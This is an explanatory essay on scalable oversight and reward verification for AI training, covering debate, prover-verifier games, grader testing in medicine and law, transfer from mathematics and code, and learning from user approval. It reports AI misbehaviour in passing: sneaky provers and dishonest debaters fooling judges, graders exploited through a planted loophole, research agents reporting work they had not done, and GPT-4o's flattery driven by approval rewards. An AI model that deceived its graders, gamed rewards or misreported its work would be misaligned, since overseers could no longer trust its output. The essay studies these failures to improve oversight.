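In a debate, two copies of a model defend different answers, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The winner earns the reward, so each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their judges.

The judge can check one step instead of a whole argument. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps. The honest side says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is left to check.

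The honest side wins a debate under four conditions. A false answer must depend on at least one false step, the honest side must be able to find that step, and the judge must both recognise the error when shown it and reject false objections to a true answer. If the honest side wins a share w of debates, Youden's index is w − (1 − w), or 2w − 1, so training favours honesty when w is above one half. But w is an average and, as with other verifiers, it can hide a loophole, because a dishonest style that wins most of its debates will spread even if most dishonest arguments lose.

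The honest side must be able to find the error, and this is the condition most likely to fail. A dishonest debater may make an argument so complicated that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. Some questions, such as whether a company should settle a lawsuit, depend on weighing many true considerations, so there is no single false step to find.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the judges had not read. The debaters could quote from the text, and a program confirmed the quotations. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate. At Google DeepMind, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. When the debaters didn't have this advantage, the results were mixed.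 These experiments mainly measured whether debate helps a judge decide. They are much weaker evidence about many rounds of training, in which the debaters would also learn the judge's weaknesses.

Prover-verifier training alternates between training the model and training its grader. In OpenAI's experiment with primary-school mathematics, a "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced a smaller verifier, and a "sneaky" prover was rewarded for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier then trained on both kinds. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. But the researchers had the correct answers, so they always knew which prover had misled the verifier. In medicine and law, people often disagree about which answer is correct.

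### What could anchor the cycle in medicine and law

In medicine, biopsies can confirm some diagnoses, and reference works can show whether a dose is within the usual range. For the rest of a reply, the best available outside standard is a group of physicians grading a sample of the model's recent work. In law, databases can confirm citations and programs can calculate deadlines, but attorneys would have to grade the analysis. Recent rulings could show when a grader's knowledge of the law is out of date.

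Testing the grader against such a standard takes far fewer human judgements than using the standard to grade every attempt. Suppose physicians grade 400 good and 400 bad replies for each test. If the grader errs on 10% of each group, the test measures both error rates to within about 3 percentage points. At five minutes per reply, each test takes about 67 hours of physicians' work.

How often to repeat the test depends on how quickly the grader gets worse. In the run where correct rewards fell from 0.80 to 0.48, the drop was about 6 points every 50 steps. Testing every 50 steps in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would take 208 tests and about 14,000 hours, or seven years of work for one physician. That is only about 3% of the work of grading every answer by hand. A separate grader that starts out accurate might need less frequent tests, but catching a loophole like the planted word "python"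 would require more frequent ones. Preventing that collapse required the exact checker at every second step, which physicians could not provide.

A test of a grader can be no more reliable than the expert verdicts it uses. Where physicians disagree, as they often did on HealthBench, a grader could become less accurate without anyone being able to tell. Attorneys would also have to replace test examples as the law changed. For a decision such as whether to settle, lawyers could test only whether the grader still agreed with them, because no record shows what would have happened under the other choice.

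## Whether new verifiers are needed: transfer and learning on the job

Verifiers for medicine and law would matter much less if training on mathematics and code also made models good at medicine and law. In 2025 Toner wrote that AI progress over the next couple of years would largely depend on which other fields have hard problems that developers can grade automatically, and on how much training on gradable tasks improves a model at everything else, an effect researchers call transfer.

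Toner guessed that developers would find ways to grade work automatically in a few more fields, covering a small part of what people want from AI. Toner also guessed that transfer would then be strong enough for a model to learn the rest from hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples. Toner was unsure how broad each set of examples could be. One set might cover "manage an online business", or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings.

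### The case for transfer

The main argument for transfer is that training on mathematics and code teaches general habits. Toner's examples are noticing a mistake and going back to try again, and splitting a problem into parts. A lawyer who discovers halfway through a memo that an exception applies needs the same habits. Before this kind of training became common, researchers had already found that adding code to a model's early training text improved its reasoning on other subjects.

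Dwarkesh Patel describes a more ambitious version in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Developers are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings will learn to work for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. It could then learn the details of a particular job from documents and corrections, as a new employee does. The model would need far more training examples than a person does, but the developer would pay for that training only once.

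Successful commercial products are weak evidence of transfer. OpenAI's Deep Research agent received good reviews for web research, a task far from mathematics. But OpenAI had also trained it on browsing tasks, and Toner couldn't tell whether the company had found a way to grade browsing at scale or had needed only a little extra training because of transfer.

### Training on mathematics, testing on other tasks

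Controlled experiments can separate the two explanations. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answer. For a mix of questions, mostly from science and engineering, either a small model compared the answer with a reference or a reward model scored the whole reply. The reward model had learned to predict people's preferences and was not given the correct answers. For ordinary chat requests, the same reward model scored the replies. The last two columns of the table show results from tests of conversation, in which an AI judge compares the model's replies with another model's.

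| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mixed questions, answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mixed questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

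Training on mathematics improved the Arena-Hard score 71% as much as chat training did, and the AlpacaEval score 45% as much. Some of this improvement may have been easy to achieve, since the starting model had not yet learned to hold a conversation. A model trained with the same kind of answer check on 46 times as many questions still scored below the chat-trained model, with 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

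A verifier suited to conversation therefore still added a lot. An AI judge graded the conversations, so some of the extra gain may come from preferences shared by the judge and the reward model. The chat-trained model also wrote longer replies, but it still led by 14 points on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. Transfer also worked in the other direction, with chat training improving mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did.

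Whether training on mathematics helps with other tasks depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. Qwen's success rate on BoxNet, a planning puzzle, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every task.

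Cheng and colleagues explain these differences by the strategies a model uses. They compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, and the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their simplified mathematical model, training eliminates every strategy except those that the training problems favour most, and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest:

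chance of a workable strategy after training = original probability of favoured strategies that work ÷ original probability of all favoured strategies

Suppose a model starts a planning task by working backwards from the goal 30% of the time, trying every option 50% of the time and asking the user for missing facts 20% of the time. In this example, training on mathematics problems eliminates asking, because the problems state all the necessary facts, and leaves the other two approaches in the same proportion. The model's chance of choosing the right approach then rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8) on a task that requires working backwards, but falls from 20% to zero on one that requires asking. Real training is less extreme, but HealthBench tests whether models ask for missing information, a skill that mathematics problems rarely reward.

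Other studies find some transfer, but it is mostly modest. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested models trained on mathematics on medical exam questions, planning and conversation, among other tasks. Reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than imitating worked solutions, which often made models worse at tasks that need little reasoning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than imitation did, but improved them little. *X-Reasoner* (2025) took a model that had already learned from worked examples and added reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its average scores on general knowledge, other subjects and questions with images by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

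Transfer can fail even between closely related skills. In the LeanPRM experiments, training a model to solve mathematics problems made it no better at finding errors in proofs. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) cites evidence that models trained to reason can be worse at recognising parody than the same models without that training.

Most of these studies measured transfer with answer keys or AI judges. A higher score on a medical exam doesn't show that a model gives better advice to a worried parent. There is also less evidence about agents than about question answering, because most openly published work trains agents in a single field and reports gains only there, according to *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026).

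### Choosing experiments

AI research is an interesting case for transfer because a program can measure the final result, but nobody grades each decision along the way. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data, the model described experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. The model could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the researchers compared the model with the best human attempt at each task.

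Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

If the expert takes 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about one thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months.

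These results are consistent with strong transfer but don't prove it, because outsiders don't know which tasks the developers trained on. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training for this skill directly, in which case the improvement would be a by-product of other training. The tasks were also designed to be easy to check, and models normally see a score after each experiment. When the researchers withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The models were also at a disadvantage because the experts they were compared with had seen the scores.

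The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. In a sample of 540 final submissions, none contained an invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention directly by measuring whether agents could match the gain from a recent human-designed training method that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that gain. Such projects produce a measurable score, so the lack of a verifier can't be the whole reason agents struggle with research.

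### The "growing chasm"

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a study that all three helped to write, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

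The agents did all the engineering without help. They failed at things that training should teach if the case for transfer is right. They backtracked from small mistakes, but both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. AI reviewers rejected every draft over dozens of revisions, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

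The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found similar weaknesses in a larger test in the natural sciences. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on open problems, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions scientists had set. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its records.

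Both studies show a large gap, but only measurements over time can show whether it is growing. The few available trends are mixed. HealthBench scores hardly changed between 2025 and June 2026, while AI progressed quickly in mathematics, though shorter replies may partly explain the flat scores. Claude Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index, a test of office work. In TasteVal, withholding the scores reduced the older and the newer model's performance by a similar share, which gives no sign that the gap is widening.

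Progress on open-ended tasks is hard to measure for the same reason it is hard to reward. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) observes that models have nearly exhausted the short, easily graded tests, and that replacements take more time and money. Peer review is an unreliable alternative. Kirgis and colleagues report that when the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

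Anthropic ran into the same problem when it built TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of research proposals on AI safety. At first, experts' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion and the removal of less confident scores raised agreement to 68%, and Anthropic estimates that researchers would agree with the final labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the final labels 60% of the time at best. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the benchmark could miss a real improvement from one model to the next. One of the benchmark's creators also says that getting better at one hard-to-verify benchmark may not help with others.

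### From short tasks to long ones

Patel doubts that practice on short tasks prepares a model for long ones, citing a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse when they handle longer texts in use than in training. Patel concedes that this may be reading too much into the remark. Amodei's remark concerns how much text a model can keep track of, which is only part of what a long project requires.

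In 2026 the best agents completed about 90% of two-minute computer tasks but far fewer of those that take a person 1.6 hours. This doesn't prove that short-task skills failed to transfer, because a long task offers more chances to fail. Long tasks don't divide neatly into short ones, but if a 1.6-hour task consisted of 48 two-minute tasks, each with a 90% chance of success and no way to correct a mistake, an agent would complete it only 0.6% of the time.

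### Results that would count for each side

In the conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan agree that transfer is one of the things to watch. Cotra points out that testing for transfer requires knowing what the model was trained on, which companies don't reveal. Narayanan says that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against the view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development.

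Open models would allow a more direct test. Developers could train one copy on mathematics and code and another on the same problems plus medical conversations, then have physicians grade both copies' advice. If the first copy achieved nearly all of the second's improvement, medical verifiers would add little. If its advice stayed the same while its mathematics improved, medical verifiers would be needed. Comparing training on short and long tasks in a similar way, with equal computing power, would test Patel's doubt. Researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended evaluations on successive models to test for the "growing chasm", as Kirgis and colleagues plan to do.

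### Learning from use

Models could also learn from the work they do for users. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is the only way to learn most skills, because people get good at things by practising them and the necessary records don't exist. The internet contains plenty of advice on negotiating but few full records of negotiations. Reed thinks simulations can't fill the gap because nobody knows how customers or opponents will react until they do. Reed also takes developers' spending on training tasks for individual skills as a sign that transfer is weak, but that spending would make sense even if transfer were strong and incomplete.

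The simplest signal from users is approval. Toner suggests that users could mark each of an agent's attempts with a tick or a cross, which would become the reward for training the next version. This works only once an agent is useful enough to attract many users. The code editor Cursor already does something similar with its autocomplete model, which learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. According to Patel, the model handles over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. A single company's way of working produces far less data, and learning from it by trial and error would be slow.

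Patel therefore favours on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, a model has a record of instructions, corrections and discoveries, which can serve as its notes. With these notes it acts like an experienced employee, but it can't keep them all. For the open model Llama 3 70B, the working memory for a million tokens of notes would take up about 320 gigabytes. Self-distillation trains the model to act without the notes as it acted with them:

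1. The model attempts a task without the notes. This version is the student.
2. The same model, with the notes in view, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's attempt. This version is the teacher.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For each token, the signal is:

signal = log-probability with the notes − log-probability without the notes

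Suppose the notes record that a company doesn't pay invoices that lack an order number. The model asks for the number 5% of the time without the notes and 90% of the time with them. The signal for asking is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05), or +2.9, so training makes the model more likely to ask. No one has to score the attempt, because the teacher supplies a target for every token. An attempt of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 comparisons, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives one result. After a serious mistake, though, the student may be in a situation the teacher would never have reached, where the teacher's probabilities are less useful. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

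Self-distillation assumes that the model drew the right lessons from the session. If the model used the wrong tax rate and nobody noticed, its notes may record that rate as company practice, and training would teach it to repeat the mistake. The student also can't learn anything from the teacher beyond what the model could already do with the notes. The method avoids grading each attempt, but someone still has to decide which sessions are worth learning from.

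In Patel's proposal, the user makes that decision with a thumbs up or down after, say, a week of work, so the user's approval is the verifier. Suppose 80% of sessions contain sound lessons, and users approve 90% of those and half of the others. Youden's index is then 0.4, and 88% of approved sessions are sound, up from 80% of all sessions. One rating also covers everything the model learned that week, so a session with nine good lessons and one bad one would probably be approved, and the model would learn all ten.

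Approval is also biased in ways that a model can exploit. Users can judge only what they notice, and they may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed to the problem. In medicine and law, the harm from bad advice may appear only months after the user has approved it.

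A developer could measure how much approval helps by training one copy of a model on approved sessions and another on the same number of randomly chosen ones. Experts would then grade both copies' later work without knowing which copy produced it. If users preferred the copy trained on approved sessions but experts graded its work no higher, training on approval would have made the model more pleasing to users without improving its work.
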